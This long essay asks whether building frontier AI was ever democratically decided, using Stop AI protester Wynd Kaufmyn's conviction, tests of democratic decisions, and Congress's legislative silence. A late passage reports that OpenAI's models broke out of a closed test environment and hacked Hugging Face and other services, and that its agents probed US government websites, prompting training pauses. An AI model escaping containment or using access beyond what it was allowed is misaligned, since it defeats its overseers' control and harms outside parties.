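# Whether building frontier AI was ever democratically decided, and what protesters who break the law would be overriding

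## The charge against the protesters and what it assumes

Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired teacher from Berkeley, California, spent part of August 2026 in San Francisco County Jail for helping to block the entrance of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. She belongs to Stop AI, a small activist group that wants governments to permanently ban the most advanced AI. Critics of protesters like her say that people who lose an argument in a democracy must keep arguing, and that those who break the law instead set themselves above everyone else. These critics assume that a democracy decided to build the AI in question. Legislatures, presidents, governors and voters have all dealt with AI in some way, and one can look up whether any of them made that decision.

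### The Kaufmyn case

Stop AI held its protest on Saturday, 22 February 2025, outside OpenAI's headquarters on Third Street in San Francisco, where the offices were closed for the weekend. Co-founder Sam Kirchner announced through a bullhorn that the protesters would lock the doors and try to keep the company from building its system, and he invited others to join "this act of civil disobedience" (KQED, *OpenAI critic arrested for SF protest ahead of activist group's criminal trial*). His co-founder Guido Reichstadter ran a steel chain through the door handles and locked it. Several people, including Kaufmyn, then sat down in front of the doors.

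According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors* (2026), OpenAI then called the police and asked them to remove the protesters. The officers explained that the group was on private property and could carry on protesting if it moved a few feet to the public sidewalk. The protesters refused, and the police cited them. So nobody had stopped Kaufmyn from speaking, but the police would not let her stay in the doorway.

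The San Francisco District Attorney announced on 9 June 2026 that a jury had convicted Kaufmyn, then 68, of four offences, all of them misdemeanours under the California Penal Code:

- interfering with a business, section 602.1(a);
- trespassing with intent to interfere with a business, section 602(k);
- unlawful assembly, section 407;
- refusing to disperse at a riot, section 409.

None of the four counts concerns AI. Someone who chained the doors of a bakery and sat in front of them could face the same charges.

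One of Kaufmyn's convictions may have been dismissed. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* reports that, according to her lawyer, Rose Mishaan, Judge Michael Begert dismissed the count of interfering with a business because of First Amendment (free speech) problems. But Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It's an Adversary Threatening Humanity*, broadcast while she was in jail, still listed that count among the reasons for her sentence. She was sentenced to 14 days in jail from 14 August, and Mishaan expected her to serve seven because each day served counted as two. She also owed fines and fees, which she could settle with 128 hours of community service, and had to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. Before the trial, she said she would plead necessity, the defence that breaking the law prevented a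 greater harm, and that she was "willing to accept the consequences", according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*.

Democracy Now! describes her as probably the first person to go to jail for protesting against the development of AI. That can only mean the first to serve a sentence, because Reichstadter was held without bond in the same jail in December 2025, after an arrest for allegedly breaking a judge's order to stay away from OpenAI's premises.

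Her case has the fullest public record, but other people have done similar things. Stop AI called a sit-in at OpenAI's entrance gate as early as October 2024. Wilkins (2026), in *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*, reported that about 13 students occupied OpenAI's office in Washington, DC, for two hours in August 2026 before they were hauled out. Others use methods that don't have to break the law. At the start of December 2026, 22-year-old Elliot Callender was on the tenth day of a hunger strike outside the headquarters of Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals. Pho (2026), in *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, sees a gap between how urgent AI safety advocates believe the danger is and how ready they are to take drastic measures.

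### What the protesters want, and who disagrees with their methods

Speaking from jail, Kaufmyn said her reasons included surveillance, lost jobs, the war in Gaza, suicides, and AI systems that might take control and kill everyone. In November 2025 she had said that she and her co-defendants saw a credible risk of human extinction within one to three years.

In its written proposal, Stop AI asks governments to permanently ban artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that is more intelligent and more economically productive than any one human across all domains. Companies would have to stop all work on general-purpose models and destroy every existing model at least as capable as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. To start, the ban would cover any neural network trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, roughly the amount the group believes GPT-4 took. Because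 GPT-4 is now an old model, a ban at that threshold would cover most of the chatbots people use. Governments would also disband companies devoted solely to building such models and track computer hardware the way they track supplies for nuclear weapons. In the United States, a new federal agency would protect the public from AI, and its members would have to believe that controlling AGI is impossible.

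These are demands for very sweeping legislation, and OpenAI could not grant most of them even if it wanted to. Kaufmyn drew the same conclusion after her sentencing, when she told reporters that the group was turning its attention from company executives to City Hall, because "they're the ones that need to stop those companies".

PauseAI, a larger movement that Joep Meindertsma founded in the Netherlands in 2023, shares much of the fear but rejects the method. It wants to halt the development of what it calls dangerous frontier AI. Its code of conduct makes every protester responsible for obeying all applicable laws. Its statement *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* describes the organisation's approach as lawful, peaceful and democratic, and acknowledges that some frightened people have "lost faith in the democratic process".

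Stop AI came out of a quarrel over whether to break the law. Kirchner and Reichstadter had both been involved in PauseAI, and they pushed for illegal civil disobedience. "I kicked them out", Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, told Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*. (PauseAI US is a separate organisation, and PauseAI has since publicly withdrawn its endorsement of it.) Elmore called her own group's demonstration at the Capitol and its meetings with members of Congress "democratic change through democratic means". She was contrasting them with the attempted firebombing in April 2026 of the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, which both PauseAI and Stop AI condemned. Many people also object to chaining a door because they don't consider it a democratic means of change.

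### Frontier AI and civil disobedience

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, which a few companies train at very high cost. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known, but xAI, Meta and several Chinese firms also train large models like these. Because the definition depends on current technology, a model at the frontier in 2023 is far behind it in 2026. Frontier AI differs from AGI in that people already use frontier models every day, while AGI is a goal that OpenAI and others have set themselves and that people define in different ways. "Building frontier AI" therefore means training one generation of models after another, each more capable than the last, which companies are already doing.

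The most widely accepted definition of civil disobedience, from the American philosopher John Rawls, is a public, non-violent and conscientious breach of law that aims to change laws or government policies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience* sets out this account and the disputes about nearly every word in it. Some philosophers would drop the requirement of non-violence, and others disagree about whether damage to property counts as violence. A slightly wider definition suits the AI case better, namely a public, conscientious breach of law meant to change a law, a policy or a practice. It includes practices because Stop AI objects primarily to something that private companies do. Kaufmyn's sit-in fits both definitions, since the group wants a government ban, acted in the open and hurt nobody, but the attack on Altman's home fits neither.

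Civil disobedience can be direct or indirect. In direct disobedience, people break the law they object to, as Rosa Parks did when she kept her seat on a bus in Montgomery, Alabama, in breach of a city ordinance on segregated seating. In indirect disobedience, people break a law they don't object to in order to protest against something else, as opponents of a war do when they trespass in a government building to hold a sit-in.

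Kaufmyn's disobedience was indirect, meaning that the law she broke was separate from what she was protesting. It is hard to see how it could have been direct, since nobody orders her to build an AI model and so she cannot refuse to build one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives similar cases: a same-sex couple cannot marry in defiance of a law that bars them from marrying, and activists cannot directly disobey police brutality. For this reason most scholars accept indirect disobedience, although a few prefer the direct kind because onlookers can see at once which law the protest is about, whereas people who see a chained door have to be told. A critic who accuses Kaufmyn of defying democracy has to make clear whether the law she broke or the thing she was protesting was decided democratically.

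### The argument in three steps

Written out, the charge looks like this:

1. Building frontier AI reflects a democratic decision.
2. Unlawful protest against it overrides that decision.
3. In a working democracy, a minority may not override a democratic decision by breaking the law.

If all three are true, Kaufmyn had no right to do what she did, however sincere she was and however great the danger seemed to her.

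Political philosophers have long debated premise 3 and have well-developed theories of when disobedience is justified even against a fairly made decision. Stop AI's proposal avoids the premise by calling the US government tyrannical for refusing to protect people from AI. This amounts to denying that the United States is a working democracy, though the same paragraph says the group would prefer amicable relations with governments. Very few critics will accept that description of the government. This report therefore accepts premise 3 for the sake of argument and examines premises 1 and 2, which people often take for granted. The charge depends on them, because if nobody decided to build frontier AI, a protester has no such decision to override.

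A critic might correctly answer that Kaufmyn defied one democratic decision, because California's legislature passed the trespass statute. But that is a much smaller complaint. It applies equally to every sit-in, including those that almost everyone now admires, and it leaves open whether anyone ever chose to build frontier AI. District Attorney Brooke Jenkins objected to the protest for a different reason. She welcomed the verdict as a rejection of the idea that protesters may endanger public safety "as a means to an end". Her objection depends on how dangerous it is to chain a door, regardless of who made the decisions about AI.

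Premise 2 depends on the meaning of "override". To override a decision is to defeat or nullify it, which goes further than protesting against it or asking those who made it to think again. Stop AI has given its critics good reason to suspect that it aims to override. It asserts in its proposal that a small group could "very easily" stop the development of AGI by repeatedly barricading the entrances of AI offices and data centres. Kirchner, speaking at the door, described trying to prevent OpenAI from building its system, and KQED found that the three defendants readily admitted preventing the company's business operations.

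Other statements suggest the opposite. In *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* (2024), an organiser adding a personal comment to the group's announcement wrote that a small group could be a thorn in OpenAI's side and draw public attention, but that actually stopping AI would take many communities acting together. The main plan in Stop AI's proposal is likewise to bring 3.5 per cent of the population into peaceful protest, a threshold the group takes from research on movements that overthrew governments. Kaufmyn said before her trial that she was "just focused on getting the message out".

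The effects of the protest that day favour this milder reading. Chaining the front door of an office closed for the weekend can hardly have delayed the training of any model. But people can try to override a decision even when they have no chance of success, and when the group boasted about barricades, it was saying what it would do with more people. Premise 2 is open to serious doubt, but it is not obviously false.

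### Four tests of a democratic decision

Premise 1 needs a standard. A loose one would make it true automatically, since almost anything that happens in a democracy happens under laws that somebody elected could have changed. A very strict one, such as a referendum on every new technology, would make it false automatically, and would leave most of what governments do without democratic backing. A workable standard lies between these. A democratic decision is a choice on a stated question, made by voters or by people accountable to them, that binds and can be revised. That gives four tests:

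- **The question was put.** Somebody asked whether to do this particular thing, in terms that allowed the answer no.
- **The right people answered.** They were voters, or officials whom voters can remove directly or through their representatives.
- **The answer had binding effect.** Someone had to act differently because of it.
- **The answer can be revised.** The same body, or a later one, can change it by ordinary means.

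Suppose a town holds a ballot on whether to build a road bridge at the old ferry landing and borrow the money to pay for it, and residents vote yes by 2,100 to 1,700. The council must now build the bridge, though a later vote could cancel it. This decision passes all four tests. If some of the losers chain themselves to the excavators every morning until the contractor gives up, they have overridden the vote, and their neighbours can make the same complaint that critics make about Stop AI. If they sit in front of the excavators for one hour to get the town to vote again, "override" seems too strong, though the town has certainly decided against them.

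If the ferry company's shareholders voted instead, and built the bridge with their own money, the decision would fail the second test. The shareholders would be answering a question put to them, and their answer would bind the company's managers, but they would not be accountable to anyone in the town.

If the local newspaper instead ran a poll in which 63 per cent of residents wanted the bridge stopped, the poll would fail the third test, because the council could ignore the result. This example counts against the protesters. Stop AI asks governments to follow "the people's expressed will" as polls reveal it, and cites a 2023 survey by the AI Policy Institute in which 63 per cent of Americans said regulators should actively prevent superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly outperforms humans. The survey is evidence of what people want, but it is not a democratic decision to stop, just as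 a company's business plan is not a democratic decision to go ahead.

The council's decision would fail the fourth test if it gave up, for 99 years and on behalf of every future council, the power to close the bridge. The test concerns whether a decision can be reversed, not whether its consequences can be. A town can repeal a vote to flood a valley, but the repeal will not bring back the village under the water. Stop AI believes that AGI would be similarly irreversible because a superintelligence could not be turned off. If that is right, even a decision that passes the fourth test on paper could be usefully revised only before AGI was built.

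The case is harder when the town decides only a related question. Suppose the council requires every bridge to have railings and a yearly inspection. This passes every test as a decision about railings, but residents will disagree about whether the council also decided that there should be a bridge. One will argue that nobody regulates what they have not accepted. Another will reply that the council took the bridge as given and tried to keep people from falling off it.

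In the last variation, no ballot takes place and the council never discusses the matter. A builder who owns land on both banks puts up a toll bridge, and no town rule forbids it or requires a permit. Protesters who block the works trespass on the builder's land, and the police may remove them. But the town has made no decision about the bridge for them to override, unless leaving the law as it was counts as a decision.

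## How companies came to build frontier AI without asking permission

OpenAI, Anthropic and their rivals needed many people's agreement before they could train a frontier model, and some of those people were public officials. But none of these officials had the job of deciding whether anyone should train one.

### What a company needs before it can train a model

A founder first sets up a company. In Delaware, where both OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, the founder files a short certificate and pays a fee. The certificate must state the company's purpose, but state law accepts "any lawful act or activity", so an ordinary company doesn't have to mention AI.

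OpenAI faced closer scrutiny because it began in 2015 as a charity. When it wanted to restructure its business as a for-profit company, the attorneys general of Delaware and California could have sued to stop it. They let the change go ahead in October 2025, after OpenAI accepted conditions on safety and on the charity's control of the company. They were acting under charity law, so they asked whether the charity's assets would still serve the purpose OpenAI had written for itself, which was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity.

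A start-up can also raise money by selling shares to private investors without any regulator judging the business. A company that sells shares to the public must register with the Securities and Exchange Commission, which checks whether the company has told investors what they need to know. The commission does not consider whether the business is good for the country, and every prospectus must state that the commission has neither approved nor disapproved the shares. Anthropic held its public offering on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, according to AFP's *Anthropic chief says claims that he wants humans to ‘surrender’ to AI* (2026).

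A US company can buy as many AI chips as the makers will sell it. Export controls require a licence to ship the most advanced chips to China and some other countries, but not to install them within the US.

The public has the most say over where data centres are built and how they get their electricity. A data centre usually needs local building approval, a grid connection and often an air-pollution permit for its generators, and in some places residents have started to vote on such projects. In July 2025 the health department of Shelby County, Tennessee, gave xAI a permit for 15 gas turbines at its data centre in Memphis, which many residents had opposed. The permit limits what the turbines emit and does not cover what xAI's models might do. The county would have assessed the same emissions if the data centre had been used for streaming films. A company that cannot get local permits can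 rent computers in another company's data centre.

The companies copied much of the internet for training data without asking, which left copyright owners to sue afterwards. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, nine months after the release of GPT-4. A court can award damages or order a company to stop using the copied work, but it is deciding who owns the text, not whether the AI should be built.

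After that, engineers start the training run. As CBS News pointed out in *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, Congress has passed no law requiring commercial developers to test their models for safety, so the companies largely police themselves. California and some other states now require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but not to apply for a licence.

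### Review before release

The federal government began to interfere with finished models in 2026. In June it briefly banned foreigners from using Anthropic's new model Claude Fable 5, an episode that the Brennan Center (2026) called chaotic. Later that month OpenAI initially limited its GPT-5.6 models to users the government had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI did this under pressure and did not want such a process to become "the long-term default". By 1 July the government had lifted its restrictions on Anthropic's most powerful models, according to the company's statement in AFP's *US govt lifts restrictions on powerful AI models, Anthropic says* (2026).

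President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a framework for reviewing frontier models that is, on paper, voluntary. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* quotes a clause stating that nothing in the order authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" for developing or releasing these models. Just Security argues that the president could not have required permits anyway unless an existing statute allowed it or Congress passed a new one.

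The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* takes the opposite view of how the framework works in practice, calling it voluntary "in name only". Outsiders cannot easily settle this, because the administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. In October, Conner still could not establish which models it covers (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026). AFP's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026) relayed a report that it would apply only to models whose developers keep them under tight control, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do.

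Even if the critics are right, the review comes too late to be permission to build. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 and Anthropic had trained Fable 5 before officials took an interest in who could use them. Still, a company that expects trouble at release may think harder about training its next model.

### How reactors and drugs differ

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 makes it unlawful to build, own or run a nuclear reactor without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose members the president nominates and the Senate confirms. People whose interests the reactor may affect can request a hearing. In February 2012 the commissioners voted 4 to 1, with the chairman against, to license two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. Accountable officials had approved a particular project that they were free to reject, so the accusation against Kaufmyn would have been much stronger against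 someone who chained Vogtle's gates the next morning.

With medicines, the checkpoint comes later. A chemist may generally make a new molecule without asking anyone, but the company cannot test it on people until it has submitted its plans to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and cannot sell it without the agency's approval. Before 1938 an American company could sell a new medicine without showing the government that it was safe. In 1937 a Tennessee firm sold an antibacterial drug dissolved in a poisonous solvent, and more than 100 people died. Congress then made companies apply to the FDA before selling a new drug, although an application took effect automatically if the agency did not object in time. In 1962 Congress ended automatic approval and required companies to wait until the agency approved the drug.

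Within 25 years, drug companies went from needing no permission to sell a new medicine, to being allowed to sell it unless the government objected, to needing the government's explicit approval. Under federal statute, frontier AI companies are still roughly where drug companies were before 1938.

### The silence of the law

The companies relied on the permissive default, the rule that an activity is lawful unless some law forbids it or requires a licence for it. Thomas Hobbes gave a famous early account of this rule in chapter 21 of *Leviathan* (1651). He wrote that subjects may act or hold back as they think best where the sovereign has laid down no rule, and that this liberty depends on "the silence of the law". His examples include buying and selling, making contracts and choosing a trade. He added that the extent of this liberty varies by time and place, depending on what suits those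 who rule.

The default applies to private people and companies. A federal agency that wanted to train its own frontier model would need money from Congress, because the Constitution forbids spending from the Treasury without an appropriation. If the government had built GPT-4, Congress would probably have voted on the funding, even if only as a small part of a defence budget. OpenAI built it with investors' money, and the government did not commission it, though it has since signed contracts with AI companies.

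The absence of a law against building frontier AI does not show that the public decided to allow it. In *Norm and Action* (1963), the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright distinguished weak permission, which an act has if no rule forbids it, from strong permission, which it has if, roughly, an authority has considered it and decided to allow it. He thought weak permission was not a norm at all, since no one has to issue it. He also noticed that people keep inventing new kinds of act, which authorities may then have to consider for the first time. Training a large neural network is one such act, and before the US government first considered it, companies had only weak permission to do it.

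On von Wright's account, some strong permissions go further than others. An authority may merely tolerate an act. It may also forbid others to prevent it, which gives the person a right, or order others to make it possible. The Vogtle licence was a strong permission that held only as long as the owners met the duties written into it.

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued in "Legal Reasons, Sources, and Gaps" (1979) that the law has gaps where it is vague or where its rules conflict, but not where it is silent. On his view, the law does not have a gap merely because it does not mention AI training. If the law gives no reason against an act, it does not prohibit that act. This follows from the meaning of the words, so no legislature has to enact it.

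*Normative Systems* (1971), by the Argentine theorists Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin, distinguishes two readings of the principle that whatever is not forbidden is permitted. If "permitted" means only "not forbidden", the principle is true by definition. If it means that the law positively allows the act, the principle is true only where someone has made a rule to that effect. Critics of the protesters need the second meaning, because a truth by definition is not a decision that Kaufmyn could have overridden.

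Under Article 5 of the French Declaration of the Rights of Man, which the National Assembly adopted in 1789, nobody may prevent what the law does not forbid. Montana adopted a similar rule for computers in 2025.

### Montana's right to compute

Montana's Senate and House passed Senate Bill 212 in March 2025, and Governor Greg Gianforte signed it on 16 April, according to Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025). The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) requires any government restriction on privately owning or using "computational resources" for lawful purposes to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". Courts call this test strict scrutiny. It is the hardest test a law can face, and MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* notes that courts generally reserve it for the most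 fundamental rights, such as free speech. The bill's sponsor, Senator Daniel Zolnikov, had already won a 2023 law protecting Bitcoin miners from undue requirements.

The act defines computational resources broadly enough to include hardware, algorithms and machine learning. A company training a frontier model in Montana would almost certainly be using them. In von Wright's terms, it would have a right to do so, because the legislature has told state and local government not to hinder it without a very good reason.

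The legislators also acknowledged in the preamble that leaders of the technology industry have said some uses of powerful computing may pose a high risk to public health and safety. An earlier version of the bill's title included a requirement for "shutdown capabilities" for critical infrastructure controlled by AI. The final act instead requires the operator to write a risk management policy after putting the system into use.

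Montana's act is the closest the permissive default has come to producing a democratic decision in favour of AI development. Elected legislators considered whether government should be free to restrict computing, decided that it mostly should not, and can reverse that decision by passing another statute. However, they voted on computing in general, from calculators to data centres, not on whether anyone should build ever more capable models. The act binds only state and local government there, has no effect on federal law, and came into force two months after Kaufmyn sat down in front of a door in California. It also suggests that the legislators did not think the law's silence protected computing enough, since they would have had little reason to pass it if the default had already been a decision to let people compute.

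### Is the default itself a public choice?

A critic can object that the law has always been involved. Companies can train models only because the state gives them a legal existence, enforces their contracts and sends the police when someone chains their doors. Legislatures and courts made the laws that provide for this, so on this view the public chose the arrangement that produced frontier AI.

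The best source for this argument is Robert Hale, an economist who taught at Columbia Law School. In "Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State" (1923), he argued that a government coerces people even when it leaves the market alone. Suppose a hungry man has no food. Other people own plenty, and the state will use force to stop him from eating it without their consent. He needs money to get their consent, and to get money he usually has to work on terms set by a property owner. The state has not ordered him to take any particular job, but its property law puts pressure on him to take one, and a different property law would put different pressure on him.

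Cass Sunstein applied this way of thinking to constitutional law in "Lochner's Legacy" (1987). In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), the Supreme Court struck down a law limiting bakers' work to 60 hours a week, ruling that it interfered with freedom of contract. Sunstein argued that the judges were wrong to treat the common law of property and contract as a natural starting point, which led them to count only departures from it as government action. In his view, the common law rules were also government action and needed to be justified like any other.

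Hale and Sunstein are right that the state shares responsibility for what companies do with the powers it gives them, and I think most legal scholars would now agree.

But these laws don't show that the public chose frontier AI. Delaware's legislators wrote a general corporation law for businesses of every kind, and trespass law was written with land in mind. In neither case were lawmakers deciding whether anyone should build frontier AI.

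The objection also proves too much. If general property and contract law amounts to a decision to build frontier AI, it is equally a decision in favour of every cigarette advertisement and payday loan that the law has not yet banned. Sunstein's argument also weakens the case of the critic who borrows it, because he wanted people to ask whether the existing distribution of rights was justified rather than treat it as settled. Stop AI is asking roughly the same question about OpenAI's right to train models.

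### The liberal defence

Others accept that nobody voted on AI but see nothing wrong with that. Free societies don't vote on most things, including which books people publish and which religions they practise. The blogger Andy Masley, in *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, imagines a town that is 80 per cent Catholic and 10 per cent Muslim, where the Muslims want to buy land and build a mosque. If the town votes on everything anyone builds, it will probably vote the mosque down. Masley calls this homogenizing democracy, in which the majority imposes its idea of a good life on everyone, and contrasts it with pluralist democracy, which gives people control over their government but protects them from one another. He applies the same reasoning to a product that a quarter of people like and half hate, and thinks it obvious that those who hate it should not be able to ban it for that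 reason alone.

Letting a government decide raises a more practical worry. The James Madison Institute argues that if the White House vets models before release, it can use its control over the labs' revenue to extract concessions that restrict free speech.

In *Against “Democratizing AI”* (2022), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich raises five objections to involving more people in more decisions about AI. The first, which matters most here, is that the call for participation rests on weak grounds because it does not answer a demand for legitimacy. On this view, a company does not need a public mandate to develop software, just as a novelist does not need one to write. The other four are that wider participation takes a lot of resources, overlaps with existing governance, can create moral problems of its own and is the wrong remedy for the injustices that worry its supporters. Himmelreich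 would still like AI to be governed more democratically, by improving the agencies and executives that already act for the public.

Seth Lazar's *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) gives a reason to think such a demand does arise. He defines power as the ability to shape other people's options and beliefs when they cannot do the same to you. He argues that companies govern people when they use computer systems to set and enforce the norms those people live under, and that governing requires proper authority and a legitimate procedure even if the results are good. His examples are systems already in use, such as the algorithms that police speech on social media, so his argument applies more easily to a chatbot that a billion people rely on than to a training run that no outsider has noticed.

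Masley does not defend everything the labs do. He worries about AI that could concentrate power or impose risks, including existential ones, that "citizens never signed up for and would hit the brakes on if they could". He compares the control people should have over such AI to the control they should have over whether their neighbours own nuclear weapons. So he and Stop AI disagree largely about how dangerous the models are. Neighbours have no claim to a vote on a mosque just because they dislike it, but they would have a claim to one on frontier AI if it were like a bomb in the garage next door.

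The liberal defence explains why no democratic decision was needed, so it does not support the charge that protesters override one. A critic who relies on it should instead accuse Kaufmyn of interfering with the freedom of OpenAI and its customers. That is a serious complaint, but it is about rights and would apply equally in a country without elections.

### Whether using AI means consenting to it

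In Vox in 2024, the journalist Sigal Samuel rejected the argument that the public consented to AI by using it. The argument is that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within about two months of its release in late 2022, and that people who use a product every day can hardly claim that someone forced it on them. Samuel wrote that consent has to be informed, and most users know little about the downsides of these systems. Many also feel that they have to use them to keep up at work. Even people who consent to a chatbot have not consented to the larger project of building AGI.

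The first of these points is weaker than it looks, because voters are often badly informed too. If ignorance ruled out consent, many referendums wouldn't count as consent either. Masley adds that users' wishes deserve weight. About a quarter of Americans say they use chatbots daily, and he objects to campaigners who say that nobody is asking for data centres. But people can like using AI and still fear the industry. Masley also reports that Americans think AI is more likely to make society worse than better, even though more people say it helps than hurts with most of the things they use it for.

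Samuel's last point is harder to answer. A customer who pays for help with a spreadsheet has decided that the help is worth the price. Nobody has asked her whether OpenAI should train something far more capable next year, and she can't use her subscription to approve of the help but reject the training. A company also trains a model before anyone outside can use it, so subscriptions cannot have authorised the first model, though they may pay for the next.

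John Locke held that anyone who so much as travels on a country's roads tacitly consents to its government. David Hume replied in "Of the Original Contract" (1748) that, by the same reasoning, a man carried onto a ship in his sleep consents to the captain's rule by staying aboard, though he could leave only by jumping into the sea. Leaving ChatGPT is much easier, but a person who cancels her subscription escapes only the product. She could still lose her job to the models, or suffer something worse, and her neighbour cannot consent on her behalf by subscribing.

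### What the companies' leaders say about their mandate

On CBS's *60 Minutes* in November 2025, Anderson Cooper asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had elected him and Sam Altman. "No one. Honestly, no one", Amodei replied (Fortune, 2025). He said he was deeply uncomfortable with a few companies and a few people making these decisions, and that this was one reason he had always wanted regulation. Reason's *Anthropic's CEO Says AI Needs More Regulation* (2025) objected that he wanted the kind of regulation Anthropic could afford. His motive may matter to a legislator weighing his advice, but it does not affect his admission that no one elected him, which brings him no obvious commercial benefit.

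Altman told the New Yorker in 2016 that OpenAI planned to let large parts of the world "elect representatives to a new governance board", because if he were a member of the public, he would wonder why the people at OpenAI got to decide what happened to him. No such election has taken place. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, which quotes the remark, criticizes OpenAI and Anthropic for never asking the public whether it wanted their chatbots.

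A year after the interview, AI leaders argued over how much authority people should eventually give AI. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees expect humanity to hand authority to superintelligent systems, and believe that in many cases it should. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted humans to surrender their free will. Castro (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Amodei distinguished letting AI govern society, which he opposes, from letting it finish a task such as designing a cancer drug. Amodei wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes",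 and accused rivals of adopting slogans about human control without changing what they build.

In these reports, all three men want people to stay in charge, but none mentions a vote that gave his company the job of building the systems. Anthropic's new shareholders cannot provide that vote, just as the ferry company's shareholders could not.

OpenAI can also stop training on its own authority. In July 2026 its models broke out of a closed test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and other services. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused major training runs for two weeks (Lazarus, 2026, *OpenAI hits pause on training in Hugging Face aftermath*). *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had moved resources to safety. In September Altman discussed with his staff whether rival labs might join a voluntary pause,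 though Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, thought the labs would find it hard to agree.

Later that month OpenAI announced a second pause, after disclosing that its agents had acted in unexpected ways while searching federal government websites. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) also quotes President Trump telling reporters that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes".

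If the public had decided that OpenAI must build frontier AI, the company would have defied that decision twice within three months, but it would be very odd to accuse it of setting itself above democracy. A critic can fairly answer that the company could have had permission to build without being obliged to. But the critic then has to say who gave that permission. Lawmakers and experts had pressed the labs to slow down, and the president wanted them to carry on, yet OpenAI's managers chose when to stop and when to start again.

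## What the silence of the US Congress does and does not show

Congress could end the permissive default at any time, since the Constitution lets it regulate interstate commerce and every frontier company sells across state lines. In May 2023 Sam Altman suggested to a Senate subcommittee that the government license the most capable models, and more than three years later Congress has not required a licence. A critic of the protesters can argue that Congress looked at frontier AI and, by leaving the companies alone, decided to let them build. When a legislature could have regulated something but passed no statute on it, lawyers call this legislative silence, and judges have long disagreed about how much anyone can infer from it.

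### How a bill can die although most legislators want it

Suppose 59 of the 100 senators and most members of the House want companies to get a licence before training a frontier model. Their bill has to get past several veto points, which are stages where a person or a minority can stop a bill that a majority supports.

A bill starts in a committee, whose chair decides whether to hold a markup, the meeting at which members amend the bill and vote on sending it to the full chamber. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, cancelled an AI markup before the August 2026 recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

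A bill that clears committee needs floor time, which the Speaker of the House and the Senate majority leader largely control. By mid-September 2026, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). House members can force a vote with a discharge petition, but that takes 218 signatures, including some from members willing to defy their own party's leaders.

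In the Senate, opponents of most bills can filibuster, prolonging debate indefinitely unless 60 senators vote to end it. The licensing bill has 59 supporters, so it fails even though only 41 senators oppose it.

If one more senator supports the bill, it can pass, but the president can veto it. Congress can override a veto only with two thirds of the votes in each chamber. If everyone votes, that means 67 senators and 290 representatives, so a vetoed bill would still fail with 66 senators in favour.

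If senators are lined up from least to most keen on a bill, a simple majority of 51 needs everyone from 50th place up, ending a filibuster needs everyone from 41st place up, and overriding a veto needs everyone from 34th place up. The political scientist Keith Krehbiel built a theory of gridlock on this idea in *Pivotal Politics* (1998). In his theory, a law can survive for years because the person in one of those places prefers it to anything the majority would replace it with. For AI bills in 2026, the 34th senator probably mattered most. President Trump wrote that September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

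After any of these failures, federal law is the same as if all 100 senators had considered licences and rejected them. So the fact that Congress has passed nothing doesn't show whether 59 senators supported licences or none did.

People can accept a system in which bills fail easily without choosing the result of each failure. A critic might reply that the veto points are democratic too, since the framers put the president's veto in the Constitution and a majority of senators could abolish the filibuster for ordinary bills, as a majority did for most nominations in 2013. Senators who keep the filibuster do share responsibility for what it blocks. But if 59 senators had voted for licences, it would be strange to tell a protester who wanted them that she was defying the will of the Senate.

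### Scalia's five explanations

In his dissent in *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987), Justice Antonin Scalia listed the things congressional inaction might mean. A county agency in California had promoted Diane Joyce to road dispatcher ahead of Paul Johnson, who had a slightly higher interview score, counting her sex in her favour under an affirmative action plan. The Supreme Court upheld the promotion by 6 votes to 3. Justice William Brennan, writing for the majority, relied partly on Congress's silence. The Court had approved a similar plan at a private company in 1979, and Congress had not changed the law since, which Brennan took as a sign that the Court had read it correctly.

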